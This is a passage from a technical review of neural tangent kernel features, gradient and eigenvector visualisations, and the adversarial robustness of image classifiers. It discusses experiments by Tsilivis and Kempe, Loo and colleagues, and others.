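$$\nabla f_i(x)=\frac{v_i^\top Y}{\lambda_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_{ij}\,\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_j)$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the entry of the eigenvector $v_i$ for training image $x_j$. The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the two images and their inner product, so the gradient of $\Theta(x,x_j)$ with respect to $x$ is a multiple of $x_j$ plus a multiple of $x$. Every gradient picture from this kernel is therefore a weighted sum of the training photographs and the chosen photograph $x$. Even a picture that looks like static is a sum of photographs of cars and aeroplanes, with positive and negative weights that make their recognisable parts cancel.

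The gradients of all the features add up to the gradient of the whole prediction, which determines the best one-step attack on the kernel machine:

$$\tilde x=x-y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f_i(x)\Big)$$

Tsilivis and Kempe therefore present the pictures as the parts that make up an adversarial perturbation. The parts add up exactly only before the sign is taken, because the sign of a sum usually differs from the sum of the signs.

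### The first five features

Tsilivis and Kempe took one photograph of a car and drew its five features with the largest eigenvalues under each of the seven kernels. The pictures looked much the same across kernels. The fourth feature seemed to represent the image's dominant colour, and the fifth seemed to pick out horizontal edges. Tsilivis and Kempe describe such features as matching human expectations.

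That is a modest kind of readability, and it agrees with what the Hermite formula suggests for early eigenfunctions.

The similarity between the seven kernels is also less surprising than it may seem. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a proof that fully connected networks of different depths are essentially the same learning method at infinite width. The Hermite formula also implies that changing the depth changes the eigenvalues but not the principal components. The five fully connected kernels therefore provide little more evidence than one would. The two convolutional kernels provide a more informative comparison because the formula doesn't cover them.

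### Usefulness and robustness of the first 100 features

Tsilivis and Kempe plotted usefulness against robustness for the first 100 features of each kernel. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be the most robust, for both datasets and across the kernels. This agrees with the earlier estimate that at most about 45 principal components of CIFAR-10 vary enough to withstand an attack of 8/255.

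Many other features fell in the upper left of the plots, where usefulness is high and robustness is low. The exact number matters little, because a feature with no predictive power would score anywhere from 48% to 52% on 2,000 held-out images and could count as useful by chance. Dots well above that range are better evidence, and the vertical scale extends to about 80%.

The robustness scale for cars and aeroplanes ends at about 60%, so even the most robust single features did only slightly better than guessing when attacked. On MNIST, both scales end at about 30% because a single kernel feature can predict only two of the ten digits.

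Tsilivis and Kempe connect the order of the features with a change they saw during training. For a given photograph, the gradient of the error starts as a coherent picture and turns into noise as training continues. A short calculation with the linear kernel suggests why. Its eigenfunctions have gradients of length $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and early in training the network has learned only a fraction $\eta\lambda_i t$ of each feature. The strength of a feature's part of the gradient is therefore

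$$\text{early: }\;\eta t\,|v_i^\top Y|\,\sqrt{\lambda_i}\qquad\qquad\text{at the end: }\;\frac{|v_i^\top Y|}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

If two features match the labels equally well and have eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the first contributes ten times as much to the gradient as the second early in training. By the end, it contributes a tenth as much as the second, although both then contribute equally to the outputs on the training images. A trained network's gradient can therefore look like noise even if broad patterns account for much of its output.

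Later theory supports the link between large eigenvalues and robustness. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proposes a defence against attacks and proves that the kernel features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related result for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. Wide networks that stop training early achieve the best possible rate of error under attack, while the error of the smallest solution that fits the training data exactly grows without bound. Stopping early leaves the features with small eigenvalues mostly unlearned, so this result is consistent with the plots. Neither paper's proof covers what the features look like.

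### The random-looking examples

Tsilivis and Kempe write that the useful non-robust features among the first 100 "seem random to human observers". But the four pictures they offer as examples come from much later in the list:

| Heading in the figure | Index | Accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
| Car features | 1,018 | 67.9% |
| Plane features | 1,081 | 68.1% |
| Car features | 8,018 | 67.9% |
| Plane features | 8,085 | 72.3% |

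None of these features appears in the plots of usefulness and robustness. The paper's readable pictures show the first five features, and its random-looking pictures show features beyond the thousandth, so the two groups differ in index as well as robustness. A useful non-robust feature from around index 50 would be a fairer comparison with the first five.

The accuracies are also hard to interpret because the figure labels them "class acc" and its caption doesn't explain the term. Given the headings, 67.9% could be the accuracy on photographs of cars alone. A function that labelled 68% of all photographs "car", regardless of content, would score 68% on cars but only 32% on aeroplanes, or 50% overall. Tsilivis and Kempe presumably checked the overall accuracy, since they call the features useful, but the figure may not show it.

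The limit on squared correlations is another reason to doubt that the figures are overall accuracies. Suppose they were, measured on the training images, and each feature's scores followed a bell curve of the same width in both classes. The four features would then have squared correlations with the labels of about 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.26. These add up to 0.80, and the total for all 10,000 features can't exceed 1. One more feature with an accuracy of 75% would add 0.31 and exceed that limit, yet the plots of the first 100 features extend beyond 75%. The limit doesn't apply to held-out images, so the figures could still be overall accuracies on those, but it would be odd for such late features to be so accurate.

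If these figures are overall accuracies, they are too far above the 54% expected from the best useless feature to be due to chance. The feature at index 8,085 would then also be more accurate than the one at index 1,081, even though its eigenvalue is much smaller.

The figure doesn't show any useless late features for comparison. The labels affect only the strength and sign of a gradient picture, so there is little reason to expect useful late features to look different from useless ones. If nearly every feature beyond index 1,000 looks like static, the random look has no special connection with usefulness.

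### Perturbations that carry over to wide networks

To find out whether these kernel features are relevant to networks of finite width, Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with $m$ = 1,000 and $m$ = 10,000 hidden units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,A\max(Wx,0)$$

The weights $W$ started at small random values and changed during training, while the entries of $A$ stayed at their random starting values of +1 or −1. At infinite width, this network has a simple kernel, in which $\angle(x,x')$ is the angle between the two images in radians:

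$$\Theta(x,x')=\Big(\frac12-\frac{\angle(x,x')}{2\pi}\Big)\,x^\top x'$$

Tsilivis and Kempe trained the network on the whole dataset at every step, with a small learning rate of 0.01, for 100,000 passes. At several points during training, they used cosine similarity to compare the gradient of the network's error with the gradient predicted by the kernel. Cosine similarity is 1 for two patterns that differ only in strength and close to 0 for two unrelated patterns of 3,072 values each.

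For cars and aeroplanes, the similarity was roughly between 0.86 and 0.96 throughout training. The kernel's one-step perturbations also lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as perturbations computed from the networks themselves, and both eventually brought it to 0%. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data could therefore compute effective perturbations without the trained weights. The gradients also matched on MNIST, but the fall in accuracy is less informative there because both attacks left the networks at 2% accuracy or less from the start.

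Tsilivis and Kempe set up the comparison to give the theory a good chance of applying. They subtracted each network's initial output, which the kernel formula leaves out, and matched the kernel's time scale to the network's by hand at one point in training. Both steps are reasonable, and neither could make unrelated patterns match so closely.

But the match is between sums of all the features, and at a similarity of 0.9, about 19% of the squared length of the network's gradient lies outside the direction predicted by the kernel. Features with small eigenvalues can contribute heavily to the gradient at the end of training, so a close match suggests that the kernel describes them fairly well as a group. It doesn't confirm the picture of any single one, because a real network could mix features with nearly equal eigenvalues differently and still have almost the same total gradient.

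Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that networks of this kind, whose weights hardly move from their starting values, can be guaranteed to do well on new data and still be vulnerable to a one-step attack. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for wide two-layer networks, but assumes that the variances of the data's components fall off slowly. That assumption fits photographs poorly, because a few components hold most of the variance in photographs.

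The experiment therefore justifies using the kernel to study very wide networks trained slowly. Cagnetta and colleagues consider it an open question whether this regime is relevant to networks used in practice.

### Keeping only the most robust features

If non-robust features make a kernel machine fragile, removing them might make it robust. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by their accuracy under attack on held-out images and kept the best $r$. The new machine's prediction is simply the sum of those features:

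$$f'_r(x)=\sum_{i\in R_r}f_i(x)$$

where $R_r$ is the set of the $r$ most robust features. They tried values of $r$ up to about 30 with the five fully connected kernels. They then attacked each reduced machine directly, using both a single step and a stronger attack with ten steps, and also tested it on perturbations made for the full machine.

On cars and aeroplanes, the reduced machines gained some robustness. Their accuracy was between about 50% and 85% with or without an attack, whereas attacks had lowered the wide networks' accuracy to 0%. Robustness was highest with an intermediate number of features and declined as more were added.

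On the ten MNIST digits, no choice of $r$ gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of an ordinarily trained model are probably not enough for robust classification, at least for the models they tried, and that something like adversarial training is needed. Ilyas and colleagues did get a partly robust network by training a new one on images rebuilt to contain mainly robust features, but they took those features from an adversarially trained network.

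The design of the test may partly explain the MNIST result. The attack limit of 0.3 is the usual one for MNIST, but it is almost ten times as large as 8/255. Also, a feature that can predict only two digits has low accuracy by itself, so its individual ranking is a poor guide to how much it would add to a combination of features.

Features that are robust individually can have a sum that is not robust. If one feature gives a photograph a score of +1 and another gives it −0.9, an attacker may need to alter the photograph a lot to flip the sign of either score. But their sum is only 0.1, and a much smaller alteration can flip its sign. A classifier's robustness therefore depends on how its features combine, so testing each feature alone isn't enough to measure it.

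The test also gives indirect evidence about how readable the features are. Robust features tended to come early in the list, so the ones kept for cars and aeroplanes probably included some like the dominant-colour and edge features. If so, a classifier built from a few features, some of which people can describe, may label roughly 80% of untouched photographs correctly. However, Tsilivis and Kempe chose the features by robustness, not appearance, and did not show pictures of the ones they kept.

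### What a gradient picture leaves out

A gradient picture describes a nonlinear feature only near one photograph, and most of the 10,000 features must be nonlinear. Such a feature can be easy to describe and still have a noisy gradient picture. Consider a feature that measures how much fine detail a photograph contains:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k>512}(u_k^\top x)^2-c,\qquad \nabla f(x)=2\sum_{k>512}(u_k^\top x)\,u_k$$

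The sum runs over all principal components after the first 512, and $c$ is the average amount of fine detail. The gradient picture is the photograph's fine detail at twice the strength. It would probably look like noise, or at best like faint edges, even though the question "How much fine detail is there?" is easy to understand.

Such a feature could plausibly help separate cars from aeroplanes, because many aeroplanes appear against a smooth sky. It would also be fragile. The components after the first 512 hold about 2% of the variance of CIFAR-10, so they typically shift each pixel value by about 9 levels out of 255. An attacker who can change every value by 8 levels could erase most of that detail or nearly double it.

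This feature is invented and may not resemble any of the four that Tsilivis and Kempe drew. But it is useful and non-robust, its gradient picture looks random, and people could still understand it. A single picture isn't enough to distinguish such a feature from a fixed pattern of random pluses and minuses.

A gradient picture can hide a broad pattern behind a steeper fine one, and it can also miss a readable pattern. Suppose a feature is the square of a score for how well a photograph matches the outline of a wheel. Its gradient picture would show a clear wheel for most photographs but would be blank for one that doesn't match the outline at all. Stretching the contrast would then bring out only numerical error.

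More pictures would settle some of these doubts. Tsilivis and Kempe say they drew features only for fairly simple models because calculating a kernel's derivatives is computationally demanding, and they suggest more complicated architectures as future work. They released their code, but little published work seems to have studied the late features since then. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* studies the largest eigenvalues of trained networks that do arithmetic or process language, so it doesn't test whether late features of image models look random.

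The description "random" is also untested. Tsilivis and Kempe did not show the pictures to volunteers, and they marked the questions about human participants as not applicable in their conference checklist. They also did not compare the pictures with real noise by a statistical measure, such as how similar neighbouring pixels are. Readers may well agree that the four pictures look random, but four are too few to show how many other useful non-robust features do.

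## Pictures of eigenvectors from trained networks

Unlike the infinite-width kernels that Tsilivis and Kempe drew, the kernel of an ordinary network changes during training, so its eigenvectors can come to reflect what the network has learned.

### Why an ordinary network's kernel changes

The kernel is made of gradients with respect to the weights, and those gradients depend on the weights' current values. A network with three weights is enough to show the effect. Let each image have two pixels, and let the output be

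$$f(x)=a\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

Taking the gradient with respect to $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ for two images, and then the inner product, gives the kernel

$$\Theta(x,x')=a^2\,(x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')+(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)(b_1x_1'+b_2x_2')$$

Suppose the training images are (1, 1) and (1, −1) with the label +1, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with the label −1. Only the first pixel predicts the label. If the network starts with $a=1$ and $b_1=b_2=0$, the kernel is the plain inner product and the two pixels count equally. Training in very small steps on squared error ends at $a=1.27$, $b_1=0.79$ and $b_2=0$, where the kernel is

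$$\Theta(x,x')=2.24\,x_1x_1'+1.62\,x_2x_2'$$

The images (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same label, and training has raised their similarity from 0 to 0.62. Both eigenvalues started at 4. The eigenvalue for the first pixel is now 8.9 and the one for the second is 6.5, so after training the useful pattern has the largest eigenvalue.

A very wide network spreads the same change over so many weights that each one hardly moves, so the kernel hardly changes. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) explains that at infinite width the kernel also does not depend on the network's random starting weights. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, a finite network can stay close to the fixed kernel throughout training if it is wide enough for the number of training examples. These guarantees are for regression, though, and *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification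 Problems* (2025) reports that the kernel diverges when a network is trained to classify.

With a fixed kernel, the labels affect only the strength and sign of a gradient picture. In an ordinary network, the labels also help shape the kernel, so training on different labels could change the patterns themselves.

### How far the kernel moves

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, followed the kernel of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, through 100 passes over CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training at a limit of 4/255. The kernel of all 50,000 training images would have been too expensive to compute, so they used 500 images, 50 from each class. Each of the network's ten outputs has its own Gram matrix, and they averaged the ten. They measured the distance between two such matrices as

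$$S(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. A distance of 0 means they differ at most in overall scale.

Under both normal and adversarial training, the kernel changed quickly and came close to its final form within about 30 passes, but the two final kernels were different. When the researchers trained a network normally for 50 passes and then switched to adversarial training, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start. The two trained kernels are therefore probably more similar to each other than to the initial one.

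Tsilivis and Kempe made similar measurements on a six-layer convolutional network, with a limit of 8/255 and 200 passes. Their adversarial kernel also moved further from its starting point than the ordinary one and settled much earlier. The ordinary kernel kept growing, and its values ended up orders of magnitude larger. That growth alone does not make any feature more or less fragile, because multiplying a whole kernel by a constant leaves its eigenfunctions unchanged up to scale.

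They also measured how much of the kernel lies in its 20 largest eigenvalues:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^2}$$

This share was significantly larger under adversarial training and stayed large. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the network learns to depend more on its most robust features. But this conclusion assumes that the features with the largest eigenvalues are the most robust, which they take from their work on fixed kernels. They did not test the individual features of these trained networks.

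Loo and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of their adversarial kernel were more evenly spread. This can be true alongside Tsilivis and Kempe's apparently opposite finding, because the two papers used different measures. Loo and colleagues used the effective rank, which is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and $n$ if all $n$ are equal. A long tail of small eigenvalues raises it. Tsilivis and Kempe's top-20 share uses squared eigenvalues, which gives extra weight to the few largest. Both measures can therefore be higher for one kernel than for another. For example, sixty equal eigenvalues and no others have an effective rank of 60 and a top-20 share of 33%, while one eigenvalue of 100 and 499 eigenvalues of 5 have an effective rank of about 460 and a top-20 share of 47%.

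The difference in effective rank may also be temporary. Li, Li and colleagues (*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2023) trained ResNet-18 for 200 passes and cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 and again after 150, a common schedule for adversarial training. The kernel barely changed between about the 10th and the 100th pass, then changed sharply after the first cut. Robust networks had the higher effective rank before that cut, but afterwards ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training gave similar values.

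In the same experiments, the kernels from different training methods were almost the same until the first cut and began to differ only afterward. Li and colleagues could therefore train on ordinary images for the first 100 passes and attacked images for the rest, and the final network was about as robust as one trained on attacked images throughout. So a kernel that has stopped changing at 100 passes may still be far from the one longer training would produce.

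### Searching for an image that matches an eigenvector

Loo and colleagues drew eigenvectors by searching for images instead of taking gradients at a photograph. Write $\psi(x)$ for the list of gradients of one output with respect to all the weights, which has more than a million entries in ResNet-18. The kernel is then $\Theta(x,x')=\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')$. An eigenvector $v_i$ has one entry for each of the 500 training images, and the researchers turned it into a direction in weight space by adding up the images' gradient lists with those entries as weights:

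$$w_i=\sum_{j=1}^{500}v_{ij}\,\psi(x_j)$$

They then adjusted the pixels of an image $x$ to maximize the cosine similarity between $\psi(x)$ and $w_i$ and, in a separate search, to minimize it, which gave two images per eigenvector. They used the network's "dog" output and report that the eigenvectors for other classes looked very similar.

A short calculation connects this search to the eigenfunctions $\varphi_i$ defined earlier. The inner product of $w_i$ and $\psi(x)$ is $\lambda_i\varphi_i(x)$, and $w_i$ has length $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so

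$$\cos\big(w_i,\psi(x)\big)=\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\;\varphi_i(x)}{\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)}}$$

The search finds an image on which the eigenfunction's output is large compared with the length of that image's gradient list. A gradient picture instead shows how to change a particular photograph to raise the output.

For a linear kernel the two methods agree, because the best-matching image is the principal component itself. For other kernels they can disagree a lot. Take the product $z_1z_{100}$ of a broad component and a fine one, with the variances of 0.3 and 0.001 used before. Its gradient picture at a photograph with $z_1=z_{100}=1$ had 17 times as much of the fine component as of the broad one. Among images of a given length, the product is largest when the two components are equally strong, so the search would show both clearly. (This assumes that the Hermite formula still holds for the unusual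 images that a search can reach.)

### Noise, edges and recognisable classes

Loo and colleagues drew the four eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each of three kernels. The eigenvectors of the untrained network's kernel looked like pure noise. After ordinary training, the images seemed to show edges of objects in the CIFAR-10 classes, but the researchers still call them "largely uninterpretable". After adversarial training, the images clearly belonged to different classes.

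Researchers already knew that searching for an image with a high class score gives recognisable results in a robust network. Either the features in the kernel or the weights the final classifier puts on them could have caused this. Eigenvectors do not include those weights, so their pictures suggest that adversarial training makes the features themselves more recognisable.

The noisy pictures are harder to interpret. If a network is very sensitive to faint patterns, a search can reach a high match by adding them, even if the eigenfunction also responds to large shapes such as wheels or wings. A noisy picture therefore does not prove that the eigenfunction ignores those shapes.

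The sample is also small, with only 24 images, all from the top of the list. The pictures that Tsilivis and Kempe called random came from beyond index 1,000, and a kernel of 500 images has fewer eigenvectors than that. The figure also does not give the accuracy of any individual eigenvector, so we cannot tell whether the noisy ones are useful non-robust features or are simply useless.

### Why the infinite-width pictures were readable

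The first five features of infinite-width kernels included a dominant colour and horizontal edges, but the first four eigenvectors of the untrained ResNet-18 looked like noise. Neither kernel had learned anything from the labels. The results don't contradict each other, because the set-ups were so different.

An infinite-width kernel averages over all possible random starting weights. One untrained network has a single set of random weights, so its kernel may contain irregularities that the average would smooth out. Tsilivis and Kempe also used shallow fully connected and convolutional networks with two classes of photographs, while ResNet-18 has 18 layers and ten classes.

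The drawing method may matter most. For a fully connected kernel, a gradient picture is always a weighted sum of photographs, and for the top eigenvectors the broad patterns in those photographs remain visible in the sum. A picture found by pixel search need not be a weighted sum of photographs.

The first eigenfunction can also be nearly constant, as the Hermite formula predicts for fully connected kernels. Almost any image then matches it about equally well, so a search that starts from noise will tend to stay close to it. Drawing one kernel's eigenfunctions by both methods would show how much of the difference comes from the method. The untrained ResNet-18 would be a good candidate. If the search makes its top eigenvectors look random, the other method should produce coarse gradients for at least some of them.

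### How robust a classifier each kernel supports

Loo and colleagues also used each kernel to build a classifier. They froze the gradient lists $\psi(x)$ of a network with weights $\theta_t$ and trained a linear model on them:

$$f(x)=(\theta-\theta_t)^\top\psi(x)$$

This model starts at zero and leaves out the original network's own predictions, so it can take only the kernel from the earlier training. The researchers trained each model for another 100 passes, either on ordinary images or adversarially. The table gives average accuracies on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with an attack limit of 4/255:

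| Source of the kernel | Ordinary images: no attack | Ordinary images: attacked | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.1% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary training | 85.1% | 41.4% (±9.8) | 84.9% | 76.2% (±1.9) |
| Adversarial training | 79.7% | 55.5% | 81.2% | 57.5% |

For comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 81.6% without an attack and 51.8% with one.

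The ordinarily trained network had almost no accuracy under attack, but a linear model on its kernel had 41.4% accuracy without training on attacked images. This is a rough estimate because the three runs varied widely. With a limit of 8/255, the same kind of model had 32.3% (±8.4) accuracy.

Loo and colleagues attribute the gap between the network and its own kernel to the order of events in training. A network's final output builds up from contributions at every stage of training, each made with the kernel at that stage. By about the 30th pass, the network had fitted nearly all the training data, mostly with earlier, more fragile kernels. The later kernel was more robust, but by then the network had little left to learn.

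The transfer tests support this account. Perturbations made for the linear models were much less effective against the fully trained network than perturbations made for the network itself, so the linear models and the network probably rely on different features. Pictures of the final kernel's eigenvectors may therefore leave out the patterns that make the network fragile.

Perturbations made for the untrained network's kernel did not transfer to the trained network at all. In Tsilivis and Kempe's very wide two-layer networks, perturbations made from the fixed kernel worked about as well as those made from the networks themselves. That similarity justified treating the kernel's features as the network's features, but it does not seem to hold for a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way.

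The table also fits poorly with the pictures. The largely unreadable kernel from ordinary training gave the best result, by about 19 percentage points. If recognisable top eigenvectors made a robust classifier possible, the kernel from adversarial training should have done best. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, but speculate that it may help to learn broad structure before fine structure, or that adversarial training is more stable when only the linear weights can change.

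Four eigenvectors are a small part of a kernel, so the most robust model may get its robustness from features that nobody has drawn. It may also weight unreadable features differently. The model has the same features available in both columns for the ordinary kernel, so the difference between 41.4% and 76.2% comes from the weights alone.

A kernel can lose robustness while changing very little. In another experiment, Loo and colleagues took a kernel after ten passes of adversarial training and trained a linear model on it with ordinary images. The model had 62.1% accuracy under attack. When they let the kernel change during this training, at a low learning rate, accuracy under attack fell to 45.0%, although the kernel moved a distance of only 0.014. Large eigenvalues dominate that distance, so their eigenvectors probably looked much the same before and after.

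### Whether the attack was strong enough

All these robustness figures come from attacks using projected gradient descent, and Loo and colleagues warn that the strength of this attack against their linear models is unproven. If the gradient of the model's error is close to zero around a photograph, the attack has no useful direction to follow and may miss a damaging change nearby.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found this problem in kernel machines. They adjusted the training images until a kernel machine fitted to them resisted projected gradient descent. One convolutional kernel fitted to 5,000 adjusted MNIST digits scored 96.3% on untouched test images and 76.6% on attacked ones when perturbations were limited to 0.3. But models trained on such images did poorly against attacks that did not use gradients or were adapted to the model, because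 the models' gradients had almost vanished.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same failure in networks trained on the robustified images from Ilyas and colleagues. The partial robustness of those networks, such as the 48.20% at a limit of 0.25, may therefore also be partly due to a weak attack. Tsilivis and colleagues report that the failure appears once the permitted change is large enough, so the figures for the smallest changes could still be roughly right.

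Nobody seems to have published a test of Loo and colleagues' linear models with stronger attacks. Li and colleagues studied the kernels again, but not these models. Until someone does, 76.2% is best read as an upper limit on the model's robustness. If a stronger attack lowered it below 57.5% and left the other kernel's figure unchanged, the results would no longer conflict with the pictures.

### Kernels that learn from data without a network

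In the more recent *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of attacks. They tested kernels that compute similarity from the distance between two images, mainly the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, but did not test the tangent kernel. They attacked each model with gradient methods and with a method that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. The latter can succeed against a model that resists gradient methods only because its gradients are uninformative.

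Most of the kernel machines passed this check, but one kind of approximation to the Laplace kernel failed. It looked robust against gradient attacks but lost much of its accuracy when the attacker estimated the gradient instead. Like Loo and colleagues' models, this approximation is linear in a fixed set of features. Yadav and colleagues still caution that tests using attacks designed for networks may overestimate how robust kernel machines are.

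On small greyscale images of clothing, Japanese characters and digits, the kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly under attack than ordinarily trained networks did. On Japanese characters, with attacks limited to 40/255, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with logistic loss, a standard error measure for classifiers, kept 73.4% accuracy. An adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%, and a Gaussian kernel machine trained on squared error kept 12.5%. The researchers tuned the width of each kernel separately, so the two machines may not have had exactly the same features, but using a Gaussian kernel clearly did not determine how robust the classifier would be. On unaltered images, the logistic version did worse than almost all the other models.

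The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. In four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines when the limit was on the root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, and better when the limit was on the change to each pixel separately.

Yadav and colleagues also tested Recursive Feature Machines, which learn their kernel from the data. These machines multiply each image by a matrix before a standard kernel compares it with another:

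$$K_M(x,x')=K\big(\sqrt M\,x,\sqrt M\,x'\big)$$

At first $M$ leaves the images unchanged. The machine fits the training labels, computes the gradient of its prediction at every training image, and replaces $M$ with

$$M_{\text{new}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

It then fits the labels again with the new kernel, and can repeat the cycle several times. If the prediction for two-pixel images depends only on the first pixel, every gradient has the form $(g,0)$. The new $M$ then removes the second pixel, so the next kernel compares images by the first pixel alone. Training the three-weight network similarly made the useful pixel count for more.

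The gradients in this formula are the ones shown in gradient pictures of the whole prediction. When a kernel machine fits its labels closely, features with small eigenvalues can dominate these gradients, as the earlier calculation for a linear kernel showed. An update could therefore stretch the images along fine, fragile directions and make the next kernel more sensitive to them.

That would be consistent with the study's finding that further rounds of learning made Laplace machines less robust. When learning the kernel improved accuracy on unperturbed images, the machine with the original kernel was often more robust, though usually by a small margin. On photographs of house numbers, however, a Gaussian Recursive Feature Machine was the most robust model in the study, and learning the kernel raised accuracy by 20 percentage points.

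## Comparisons across networks and the source of the noise

Suppose two networks are trained on the same photographs but start from different random weights. The patterns their gradient pictures share presumably come from the photographs or the architecture, and the rest are specific to one network.

### How far retrained copies of a network disagree

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the two parts. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, changing only the random starting weights and the random choice of images at each training step. All the copies reached an accuracy of 87% to 89%. For each photograph, the researchers computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's gradient across the copies, and compared their overall sizes:

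$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59 for these photographs, and the averages across the datasets tested ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. A single copy's gradient is the shared mean plus its own deviation, so the shared mean makes up about $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$ of its squared length, or 26% at a ratio of 0.59 and 16% at 0.44. In one photograph of a golf ball, the area that stood out in a single copy's picture hardly overlapped with the area that stood out in the average.

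If the deviations are independent, averaging $n$ copies multiplies the ratio of the shared part's length to the deviation's length by $\sqrt n$. Thirty copies would raise it from 0.59 to 3.2, and the shared part would then make up about 91% of the average's squared length.

The deviations come at least partly from training, not just from the starting weights. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found no correlation between the gradients before and after training, and the trained gradients were at least ten times as large. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy the same starting weights, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random choices during training also produce much of the disagreement.

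Wider networks tended to disagree less, and this kind of disagreement should vanish at infinite width. The late eigenfunctions that Tsilivis and Kempe drew for infinitely wide networks still looked random, so one network's training noise can't explain those pictures.

It is less clear whether a network uses the noise in its own gradients. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) removed high frequencies from gradients and found that the resulting maps scored better on measures of how faithfully they reflect the network. This suggests that the discarded detail doesn't account for much of the network's behaviour. Still, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the method used to draw the maps.

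### Averaging the perturbations of 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the same idea to attacks. They suspected that perturbations contain recognisable shapes, but that each network adds its own noise and captures only part of them. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and attacked each one with 270 downloaded networks of many architectures. To get more perturbations, they followed *SmoothGrad* (2017) and gave each network ten copies of the photograph with slight random noise added. They averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph into one picture.

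Groups of twelve people each looked at a quarter of the averaged pictures and chose one of the 20 class names for each. The researchers also gave the pictures to VGG-16, a network they had left out of the 270, and tested how much the perturbations lowered the accuracy of four held-out networks. The table gives the results for a many-step gradient attack:

| Measure | Perturbation from one network | Average over 270 networks |
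|---|---|---|
| People who named the original class | not tested | 80.7% |
| VGG-16 named the original class | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy of the four networks under attack | 63.3% | 13.2% |

Guessing gives 5% in the first two rows, and the four networks scored 81.8% without an attack. The human figure leaves out the best and worst score in each group.

When Menn and colleagues averaged only the 270 perturbations of the untouched photograph, the objects were fainter but still visible, so the noisy copies did not create the shapes. Averaging also made the perturbations from different attack methods more similar. Within the outline of the object, their cosine similarity was 0.13 to 0.31 for a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 for the averages.

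The drop to 13.2% is less surprising than it looks, because the single-network perturbation came from a ResNet-50, one of the four test networks, and had to fool the other three by transfer. Each perturbation changed every pixel value by the same amount, 2% of the full range, but one that fools 270 networks on average is naturally better at transferring. The result shows that averaging preserved something harmful to new networks, but not that the readable part is what fools a network when an attacker targets that network alone.

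Menn and colleagues also applied the averaged perturbation only inside the object's outline or only to the background. Perturbing the object lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, and perturbing the background lowered it to between 61% and 69%, even though the objects covered less area. This agrees with their view that the readable shapes cause the drop in accuracy. But most of the evidence for an object's class lies within its outline, so an unreadable pattern might also lower accuracy more there than in the background.

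### Which shapes survive the averaging

In these attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, the visible shape is the original object with light and dark reversed. Adding it to the photograph lowers the object's contrast. People were therefore naming an object already in the photograph. They could also name it from a faint negative of the photograph, which would reveal nothing a network had learned.

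The architecture may contribute too. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that maps from a network with completely random weights still did slightly better than random noise on one standard measure. So part of what 270 image networks share might come from how such networks process any photograph.

The experiments with relabelled images depend on patterns that belong to the target class, and the averages provide less evidence about these patterns. When Menn and colleagues pushed a hen towards "cock", the crest grew larger and redder, and a Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes. For unlike classes, such as a car and a snake, the networks made the change in different ways and the patterns tended to cancel. Menn and colleagues suggest that readable features partly explain the relabelling results. But the fixed shift on CIFAR-10 turns frogs into "horses" and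 ships into "trucks", and a new network learned from those perturbations even though they came from a single source network.

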